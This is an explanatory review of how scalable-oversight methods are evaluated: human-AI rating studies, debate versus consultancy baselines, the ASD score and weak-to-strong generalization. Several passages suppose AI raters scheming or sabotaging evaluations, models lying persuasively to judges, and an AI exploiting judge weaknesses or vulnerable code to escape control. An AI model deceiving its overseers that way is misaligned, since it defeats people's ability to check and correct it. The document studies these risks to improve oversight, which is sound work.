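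The largest study of this kind, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, has a clearer example. Its 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. A vote of three raters settled each item. In one form of assistance, Gemini split an item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

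| | Unassisted people | People with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Gemini alone was right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Gemini alone was right on about 63.4% of the items. People scored slightly lower without its help and slightly higher with it, so this form of assistance passes both the test of improving on unassisted people and the test of beating the AI. However, of the items that Gemini got wrong, assisted people got roughly 200 fewer right than unassisted people did.

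The other form of assistance listed three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7%, and accuracy where Sonnet was wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The list often contained the right answer, but raters seldom chose it when Sonnet favored another. In the dataset on deceptive messages, raters who picked from such a list chose the right answer only 11% of the time.

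With help, the raters also missed more of the detailed unsafe robot plans. They judged 89.7% of these plans correctly without help, but 81.2% with Sonnet's lists and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. Their accuracy on safe plans rose. This shift is dangerous because carrying out an unsafe plan will usually do more harm than refusing a safe one.

The assistance may not be responsible for the whole decline. The researchers recruited raters for each condition separately and can't show that they assigned them at random. On two datasets, the models used for the AI-alone baseline had web search but the assistants didn't, so raters sometimes saw worse answers than the ones scored as the AI's. But accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell by 14 to 16 points with two models and two forms of help. Jain and colleagues, who ran separate conditions within the same round of recruitment, also found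 that people made more mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong after seeing its reasoning and verdict.

### When a less accurate check is worth having

An assisted person who scores below the AI alone should sometimes be removed from the task. If the only goal is to identify fake hotel reviews, a person who lowers accuracy from the AI's 73% to 69% costs money and adds mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept improvement over the person alone as a reasonable goal mainly where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

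But a person who is less accurate than the AI can still be valuable if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 two-choice questions and a person on 750, and that their errors are independent. Giving the person the final say would cut accuracy from 90% to 75%. Suppose the company instead accepts an answer only when the two agree, and sends disagreements to an expert who is always right. The person disagrees with 75 of the AI's 100 errors and with 225 of its right answers. The expert therefore reviews 300 cases, and 25 errors get through instead of 100.

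An AI assistant could raise the person's accuracy to 88% while leading them to disagree with only 20 of the AI's errors and 40 of its right answers. The expert would then review 60 cases instead of 300, but 80 errors would get through. The person would be 13 percentage points more accurate but much less useful as a safeguard.

People and AI find some of the same questions hard, so their errors are not independent, but there is evidence that they also make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted people were right in more of the cases that Sonnet got wrong than Gemini was, although they were less accurate overall than either model. In one set of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions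 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

This argument holds only if people form their own judgment, which seeing the AI's verdict tends to prevent. It also requires a good way to settle disagreements. In the same study, accuracy would have been 78.0% if the right source had been chosen whenever either people or Sonnet had the answer, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Sending disagreements to an expert avoids the need for such a rule, but works only where experts exist and have the time.

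Another reason to keep the person is that the AI may not be trying to be accurate. The AI-alone baseline predicts the AI's later behavior only if the AI keeps answering as it did in the test. A model that deliberately gave a harmful answer to one question in a thousand could still be right 99% of the time. No person would beat its average accuracy, and a person who deferred to it would approve every harmful answer. One reason Jain and colleagues give for keeping people involved is that AI raters might scheme and sabotage the rating process.

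If the AI might sabotage its work, its average accuracy is a poor reason to dismiss the person, but the person may not catch the sabotage. Deliberate errors may be harder to spot than honest ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, many of the people who overcame a wrong answer had caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, and the researchers warn that a competent deceiver would not leave such contradictions. Xu and colleagues found that splitting questions into smaller ones helped with reading and factual research but not with detecting deception. They suspect that the smaller questions drew attention to what a conversation was about and away from whether the AI was being deceptive.

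The AI-alone baseline is therefore a good test when the person will have the final say, the AI is honest, and the company could do without the person. If the person is there as a safeguard, beating the AI is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify them.

### Measuring the errors people catch

The useful score for a safeguard is the share of the AI's errors that people catch, which is their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. The experimenter should compare it with the share that people catch without help on the same AI answers.

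As in code review, the share of AI errors that people catch has to be reported with the false alarms, which here are the right answers they reject, because even a coin toss catches half of the AI's errors on a two-choice question. A form of help is clearly better if people catch more errors without rejecting more right answers. By this standard, showing both arguments looked promising in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. It made people more accurate where the AI was wrong, with no sign of a loss where it was right, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

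*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) is a rare experiment with this score as its main outcome. People had to choose the legal provision that applied to a piece of illegal online content, with AI help that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, the odds of a right choice were about 11 times higher with "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the options instead of recommending one, than with conventional explanations. But this ratio doesn't show how often people chose correctly. If people with conventional explanations caught 10% of the AI's errors, for example, those with evaluative assistance would have caught only about 55%.

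This score takes more questions to measure when the AI is more accurate. Estimating the share of errors caught to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 100 errors, which means 1,000 questions if the AI is right 90% of the time and 10,000 if it is right 99% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had only 12 questions on which the AI was wrong.

An experimenter can save money by adding wrong answers, but people who often see errors will probably be more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. They might catch half of the errors when every second answer is wrong, but far fewer after a month in which nearly every answer was right.

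## How much of debate's benefit depends on what it is compared with?

In a debate, an AI that lies faces an opponent that knows as much as it does and can point out the lie to the judge. Debate should work if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Experimenters have compared it with several alternatives, and the same debates can look much better than one alternative and slightly worse than another.

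### What the judge gets instead of a debate

Most experiments use one or more of these comparisons:

- No help: the judge sees only the question and the possible answers.
- The AI's answer only: the judge sees the AI's answer without any argument for it, and decides whether it is right.
- Assigned consultancy: one AI argues for an answer that the experimenters chose, which is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask it questions.
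- Open consultancy: one AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right.

Of these, open consultancy comes closest to isolating what the opponent adds.

In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this setup as a worst case of RLHF, with the consultant standing in for a chatbot that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. The even split also means that a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time.

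This makes assigned consultancy easy to beat. As Recchia and colleagues note, such baselines can also lead judges to trust the AI too much.

### Stories that the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues used questions about stories from QuALITY and reduced the options to two answers. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The researchers wanted experts who could stand in for very capable future AI, so they drew 12 of the 19 participants from New York University's debate team. They also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The study had no separate group of judges without help, but judges stated their initial beliefs, which were within five percentage points of 50% in 91% of debates.

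Khan and colleagues tested the same kind of question, using AI models as the experts throughout. For each turn, a version of GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate arguments and submitted the one that a model rated most persuasive.

| Experts and judges | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Gain over no help | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 34 points | 10 points |
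| AI experts, human judges (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 28 points | −2 points |
| AI experts, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 28 points | 10 points |
| AI experts, AI judges (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 28 points | 22 points |

In each of the last three rows, debate scores about 28 points higher than a judge without help. Compared with consultancy, it scores 2 points lower in the first of these rows, 10 points higher in the second and 22 points higher in the third.

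The 2-point loss is small enough to be chance, but debate's usual lead is missing because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies were easy to spot. Human consultants lied much better, and persuaded the judge 40% of the time when they argued for a wrong answer. The 22-point gain arose instead because consultancy helped the AI judges little, leaving them only six points more accurate than they were with no help.

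Debate's lead over consultancy can also grow because consultancy gets worse. When human experts took GPT-4's place, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, so half of the 12-point swing in debate's favor came from a worse baseline. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made their AIs more persuasive, with AI judges becoming more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Tracking only the difference would overstate how much debate improved.

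Two other comparisons make debate look worse. AI judges that could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, about 17 percentage points more often than in debates. When debaters could submit only quotations, without arguments, AI judges were also more accurate than in full debates. Much of the 28-point gain on these questions must therefore come from the debaters finding the right passages, and their arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

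### When the consultant chooses the answer

With human experts, much of debate's lead over consultancy depends on having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant did so. Their average was 74%, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. If the consultant were instead right 86% of the time, the average would be 84%, the same as debate, and at 90% consultancy would be slightly ahead. This calculation somewhat favors consultancy, because a consultant who errs honestly will tend to err on hard questions, where judges are probably easier to mislead.

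Kenton and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on nine sets of questions, with AI judges and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the expert. When the answers were assigned, debate beat consultancy on every set. The researchers then looked only at the consultancies in which the expert was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. The expert would have chosen correctly on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

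For debate, they treated one debater as arguing for the AI's own choice and the other as arguing against it. On the questions about hidden texts, judges were now more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did worse with debate. The researchers had changed only which consultancies they counted, and the arguments and judges were the same as before.

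However, the consultant succeeded largely because judges deferred to it. When the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in a debate than in a consultancy. When it had chosen correctly, they were slightly less accurate in a debate, and this affected the average more because the AI was usually right. Kenton and colleagues consider catching wrong answers more important for training. Open consultancy is therefore a fairer baseline for debate's average accuracy, but a higher average doesn't make it better oversight.

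### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge guarantees that the debaters have something useful to reveal. But people who oversee a very capable AI may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. Kenton and colleagues therefore included math, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model.

Debate's advantage over no help mostly disappeared on these questions. The weakest of the four judges and the judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, and an early Gemini model showed no statistically significant difference. A paper that compared debate only with assigned consultancy would have shown debate doing better on all of these questions.

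Elasky and colleagues (2026) dropped assigned answers entirely. One AI, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends it. A second AI, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker judge then marks the solution correct or incorrect. They mainly compare this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

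The study tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives little credit for approving everything. Debate improved the score by 14.0 points with both a pair of Qwen models and a pair of Gemini models, and by 15.7 with a pair of Claude Opus models. With the other two pairs, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Where debate helped, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. More text alone doesn't explain the gain, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems.

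For the first Qwen pair, they also replaced the small judge with a model as large as the debaters, using the same transcripts. They tried simpler instructions too, which left out the original warnings to be skeptical of the proposer's defense.

| Macro-F1 (out of 100) | Small judge, skeptical instructions | Small judge, simpler instructions | Large judge, skeptical instructions | Large judge, simpler instructions |
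|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Open consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Gain over answer only | 17 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Gain over open consultancy | 14 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

In all four versions, judges scored between 83 and 85 with a debate, but the gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 2 because judges without a critic did better when they were larger or had simpler instructions. The skeptical instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to work through an example itself, which apparently led the small judge to reject correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues treat the 7-point gain as the more robust estimate for this pair. The last two columns are less relevant to overseeing stronger models, since the judge there is as strong as the debaters, but they show how much of a reported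 gain can come from the judge doing poorly without debate.

The table leaves out the critic's own verdicts. On the three pairs where debate helped, judges who had seen the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer could have used the critic's verdicts without a judge, with almost no loss in average score.

### Gains that a coin toss could match

Two other papers from 2026 report large improvements over judges without help. In both, tossing a coin would have produced much of the improvement.

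Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 exam questions on which two strong AIs disagreed and one of them was right. Small AI models were the judges. In the paper's new method, the two AIs look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. Once they agree, or after five rounds, the judge reads the exchange and decides.

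| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge with no help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate consultancies | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate AI of the pair, alone | 64.6% |

Judges who saw a debate scored almost 30 points higher than judges with no help. But judges with no help had to choose among all the exam's options, while debate judges chose between two answers, one of which was always correct. On average, the arguments did not help debate judges do better than random guessing between the two, which would have scored 50%. Judges who read two separate consultancies scored almost 8 points higher than debate judges.

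Disagreement resolution was 12.9 points more accurate than debate. However, when the two AIs reached agreement, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the AIs' joint answer, and it is lower than the accuracy of the better AI alone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the danger that the AIs will agree on a wrong answer, and the judge offers almost no protection against it.

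The choice of judge mattered here too. With one pair of AIs, the researchers grouped judges by how well they did without help. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. An experiment with only weak judges would therefore have favored disagreement resolution. A judge needs skill to decide a debate but not to adopt the agreed answer.

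In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used another baseline, what the same people believed before the debate. They divided 507 people among five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and participants chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

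| Human judges | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| Assigned consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | −2.5 points |

Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount with debate and fell slightly, but not significantly, with consultancy. The difference between these changes was almost 19 points in debate's favor. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it finished only 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for an 8.9-point gap.

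The debate group also started below 50%. If its members had answered by tossing a coin, their accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points on average, more than half of the improvement the paper reports. The result is still encouraging, because people who start with a false belief are often hard to persuade. It is weaker evidence that people can tell which side of a debate is right, since a final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above chance.

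The results for one AI judge in the same paper show why a win over consultancy can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy started at about 85%, then fell to 79% after debates and 77% after consultancies. Debate did slightly better than consultancy, but the judge was more accurate before either, though the decline after debates fell just short of statistical significance. Another AI judge, GPT-5.2, improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate.

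### A method that wins by doing nothing

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that, because a fair comparison is hard to find, researchers should stop ranking methods by the judge's accuracy. It describes a "weak baseline problem" in which a gain over no help may come from the added information alone, and beating assigned consultancy mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues had already called assigned consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

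Comparing methods directly by accuracy, without a baseline, also fails, because it can favor a method that involves no oversight. Sudhir and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenTrust, a deliberately useless method in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it completely. On a sample of school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have been more than 90% accurate. It would beat any method in which a weak judge sometimes rejects a right answer and seldom catches a wrong one.

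They propose to measure instead how much an AI gains with the judge by telling the truth. The experimenters run each question twice, telling the AI to argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. In each run, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI is defending. The agent score difference (ASD) is:

ASD = log(probability of the true answer when the AI defends it) − log(probability of the false answer when the AI defends it)

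Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI defends it, and the false answer a probability of 0.6 when the AI defends that. The two numbers can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. With natural logarithms:

log 0.8 − log 0.6 = −0.223 − (−0.511) ≈ 0.29

The score is positive because the AI persuades the judge more by telling the truth than by lying. If developers trained the AI on this judge's verdicts, they would reward honesty only slightly, because a lie is still fairly convincing.

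Under OpenTrust, the judge gives a probability of 1 to whatever the AI defends, so the AI gains nothing by being honest and the method's ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0. The same method would rank first if experimenters measured accuracy instead.

In a debate, the judge hears both sides in either run. If the debaters are copies of the same model and speak at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript, and the two probabilities add up to 1. A judge who gives the true answer 0.8 must then give the false one 0.2, so the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.39. For this kind of debate, ASD contains the same information as the judge's score. For consultancy, ASD differs from accuracy because accuracy also depends on how often the consultant is right.

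Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure in a small demonstration with 100 school math problems and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The stronger AIs were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the two Claude models sometimes had a calculator that the judge lacked. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, the researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms. On that scale, ASD runs from −2 to 2, and OpenTrust still scores zero.

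| | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No help | 1.24 |
| One AI argues, judge asks no questions | 1.23 |
| One AI argues, judge asks questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored best, and the judge would have done better without consultancy. Letting the judge ask questions apparently gave a dishonest consultant more chances to mislead.

Debate's lead over no help is harder to interpret in ASD units. An ASD of 1.24 for a judge without help corresponds to an average probability of about 81% for the right answer, and an ASD of 1.42 for debates in which both sides speak at once corresponds to about 86%. Debate thus raised the judge's confidence in the right answer by about five percentage points. This resembles the small or absent advantage that Kenton and colleagues found when nothing was hidden from the judge. The new measure removes the comparison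 with an assigned consultant, which makes debate look better than it is, but debate's benefit on such questions still looks modest.

### Limits of the new score

A judge without help scored 1.24 because GPT-4o-mini could solve most of the problems on its own. An AI that defends the right answer scores well with such a judge even if the judge ignores its arguments. A positive ASD can therefore come entirely from what the judge already knew. To learn what a method contributes, the experimenter still has to subtract the score of a judge without help, though ASD makes that subtraction more meaningful.

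The measure also depends on AIs lying well when told to, and Sudhir and colleagues say their results assume that current models can do this reasonably well. The 2023 experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. Its results allow a rough estimate of ASD if the share of verdicts an expert won is used in place of the judge's probability. Human consultants won about 88% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 40% when arguing for the false one, while GPT-4 won 74% and 13%.

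| Rough ASD (natural logarithms) | Human experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 0.79 | 1.74 |
| Debate | 1.66 | 1.27 |

By this estimate, debate is clearly better than consultancy when the experts are human, but worse when the expert is GPT-4. Consultancy scored high with GPT-4 because GPT-4 was bad at lying, so the score is weak evidence of how the method would fare with a more skillful liar. Chatbot developers train their models to be honest, so a test that relies on telling models to lie may overrate a method until models learn to deceive. A model that lies on its own initiative may also behave differently from one told to lie.

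Like the accuracy scores it replaces, ASD requires known answers, because the experimenters have to tell the AI which side to take.

Even where experimenters can calculate ASD, a positive value doesn't show that a judge is good enough. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 in the earlier example gave an ASD of 0.29, but 0.4 and 0.3 would give the same result because only the ratio matters. With those lower probabilities, the judge leans toward rejecting the true answer even when the AI defends it. Training on this judge's verdicts would still reward honesty somewhat, but the verdicts aren't reliable enough to act on yet.

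An average can also hide dangerous exceptions. Suppose a method scores 1.6 on 95 questions and −1.6 on the other five, where the judge strongly prefers the lie. Its average is 1.44, higher than any version of debate in the demonstration. An AI that learned to recognize those five questions could lie successfully on each. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at a method's worst scores, since a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for an AI to escape its developer's control.

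*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets in advance the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the AI says, instead of averaging over questions. The judge accepts a claim only after it passes enough separate checks, each of which must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. That minimum is known when the judge checks a conference schedule against a random entry in a fixed list of requirements, but not when the judge decides which of two AIs argued better.

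## What does the fraction of the gap recovered measure?

Debate and the other kinds of AI help are meant to improve a judge's verdicts. Burns and colleagues instead assumed that the supervisor would stay weak, and asked how good a model could become by learning from the supervisor's flawed labels. They worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was formed to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Their December 2023 paper used the performance gap recovered (PGR) as its main score.

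### A small model in place of a person

Nobody could test how well people supervise superhuman AI, because it did not yet exist. Burns and colleagues therefore had a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman AI. All their models came from the GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text before the experiment. Training the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

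For most tasks, the researchers trained the small supervisor on half of the training questions and had it label the other half for the student. They then scored the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model (the copy trained on ground truth) on separate test questions.

Unlike Bowman's experiment, this design needs no human participants, so researchers can test an idea and get a score quickly. It also works for any pair of models and any task with known answers, so researchers can vary the size of either model and look for a trend.

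The researchers hoped the student would do more than imitate its supervisor, since a model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably also judge to some extent whether the code does what the user asked. But the student could learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. A student that did this perfectly would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor, so its PGR would be zero.

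### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues first trained students on the weak labels in the ordinary way, with nothing to discourage imitation.

| Task | What the model has to do | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer two-choice questions on science, ethics, reading and so on | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
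| Chess puzzles | Find the best next move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size |
| Reward modeling | Predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of models, which was not an obvious result. But for reward modeling, the plotted accuracies all lie between roughly 60% and 72%, so the whole gap is at most about 12 points, and recovering a tenth of it improves accuracy by about one point.

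Reward modeling is also the task closest to how OpenAI trains chatbots, since RLHF uses a model of human raters' preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research. The "ground truth" for this task was the raters' choices, so even a PGR of 100% would have shown only that the student predicted those choices as well as a model trained directly on them, not that the raters were right.

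In chess, PGR fell as the students grew. With the weakest supervisors, larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, although they were capable of much higher accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose a supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and its students solve 35%, whatever their size. If the ceiling is 50% for a small student and 80% for a large one, PGR falls from 25% to 10%. The large student performs as well as the small one, but the supervisor draws out a smaller share of the large student's ability, which is a bad sign for a method that people hope to use on ever more capable models.

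Training in smaller steps raised PGR in chess, especially for the larger students. In this procedure, called bootstrapping, the weak supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labeled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest. In early tests, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

PGR doesn't take into account how well the student did before it saw any of the supervisor's labels. The chess experiments also measured this, and some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after training on the labels than before. The model had already learned some chess from records of games, and the weak labels made it worse. The score from before this training plays the same role as the AI-alone baseline in experiments with human judges. A student can beat its supervisor, and so have a positive PGR,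 while doing worse than it would have without supervision.

### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

Ordinary training penalizes a student for disagreeing with a label, even if the label is wrong. If a supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions, a student that was always right would agree with it on exactly 70% of them. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, so the students must have picked up some of its mistakes.

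To counter this, the researchers added an auxiliary confidence loss. A "loss" is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and theirs had two parts:

Loss = (1 − α) × penalty for departing from the supervisor's label + α × penalty for departing from the student's own firm answer

The student's firm answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. The researchers set the cutoff so that half of the answers in each batch were yes, since about half of the correct answers were yes. The weight α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

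Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student gives it 90%, which rounds to yes. Ordinary training sets the student's target at 0.30, which pushes it toward the supervisor's estimate. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can largely keep its own estimate. If the student is confidently wrong, the same formula preserves its error. The method therefore depends on the student already being right on most of the questions where it is confident.

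For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap with ordinary training and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The resulting model's absolute performance was lower than the 80% suggests. Burns and colleagues described the model as typically performing "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5", even though the student was GPT-4. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and GPT-3.5 ran the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

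Both descriptions are correct because GPT-2 was so weak. GPT-3.5 had already achieved most of the improvement in accuracy between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4 on these tasks, so a student can recover most of the gap and still lack what makes GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5. A researcher looking for promising methods should be impressed that such a weak supervisor achieved this. But a company that wants to use GPT-4 to check whether code is safe would get judgments only about as accurate as an older model's.

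The confidence loss didn't work on the ChatGPT preference data, so for reward modeling the researchers trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without the raters' preferences, before it saw any labels. This improved the student, but it also raised the ceiling by improving models that then learned from ground truth. Using the old ceiling would have overstated how much of the gap the supervision recovered.

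Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the practiced student 64%, the old ceiling 70% and the new one 72%. Against the old ceiling the student has recovered 40% of the gap, but against the new one only 33%. Burns and colleagues used the new ceiling, and PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. A reader who saw only an improvement in PGR could not tell whether a paper had updated the ceiling.

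### Why the scores may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiments differ from people supervising superhuman AI. Both could make the PGR too high.

The first difference is called imitation saliency. A future model that has read enormous amounts of human writing will probably be good at predicting what a human rater would say, so it could easily learn to give that answer instead of the right one. The large models in the experiments had no comparable experience of small models' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did.

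To test how much imitation could matter, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test is deliberately extreme, since real questions don't come with the rater's answer attached, but it shows that the 80% result depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

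Further experiments trained students on artificial labels with the same number of errors in different patterns. When the errors were random, students became much more accurate than their labels. When the researchers built a supervisor whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on it. So two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different PGRs.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. The large models were pretrained on human text that probably contained questions much like those in the tests, along with good answers. Supervision may only have had to elicit those answers. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may not appear in human writing, and could be harder to elicit.

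Burns and colleagues checked this with two image models, ResNet50 and ViT, that had learned only from unlabeled pictures. The students were small classifiers built on top of these models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier from 2012.

| | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 58% | 42% |

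Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so leaked answers can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalization, though the experiment doesn't show how much leakage contributed on the language tasks. PGR and accuracy also rank the two students in opposite orders. The ViT student classified more pictures correctly but recovered a smaller fraction of its larger gap. This is one of several awkward results of dividing by the gap.

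Another reason for caution is that the researchers scored students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. This tends to favor ideas that happen to suit the test questions. To guard against this, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the methods were ready, so the headline result for GPT-4 is less exposed to the problem than the results for smaller models.

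The same paper suggests how much access to ground truth can help. Students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop training, PGR on the language tasks was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than when they used only the weak labels to decide. They called this "cheating" and did not count it as valid, since nobody supervising a superhuman model would have the correct answers.

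Even without these problems, a high score would not be enough for Burns and colleagues. They wrote that aligning superhuman models in high-stakes settings will require an extremely high degree of trust, which strong benchmark performance alone can't provide. Researchers would also need to understand when and why a method works. Their own results show the need for this understanding, because they could not explain why ordinary training did fairly well on the language tasks and badly on reward modeling.

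### The student's knowledge and the supervisor's

PGR is most useful for finding out whether poor supervision is limiting a model's performance. Suppose two students each reach 85% accuracy after learning from a supervisor that is right 80% of the time. With correct labels, the first could have reached 86% and the second 98%. Both have the same accuracy and the same improvement over the supervisor, but the PGR is 83% for the first and 28% for the second. The lower PGR shows that the second model is capable of much higher accuracy, which better supervision might produce.

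For this reason, PGR suits researchers comparing training methods on the same models and task, and they still use it that way. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reported PGRs of up to 100% for some models on math problems, and in 2026 Anthropic reported a PGR of 97% for methods that AI agents had found. Even at 100%, the number of problems the student solves depends on the ceiling.

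The measure is based on the idea that the ceiling represents what the student knows and the supervisor only helps to bring it out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this account is complete by pairing four small open models with three larger ones and training each pair on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

| | Average accuracy |
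|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after learning from the supervisor | 82.5% |
| Usual ceiling (student trained on ground truth) | 86.3% |
| Ceiling that includes what only the supervisor knows | 89.2% |

On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. It should have done badly on these questions if it had contributed all the knowledge itself, so Goel and colleagues conclude that it had learned some things from the supervisor that training on ground truth had not brought out. Some of those right answers may reflect chance differences between training runs. Much of the student's success still came from drawing out its own knowledge, since it was right 71.9% of the time where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right.

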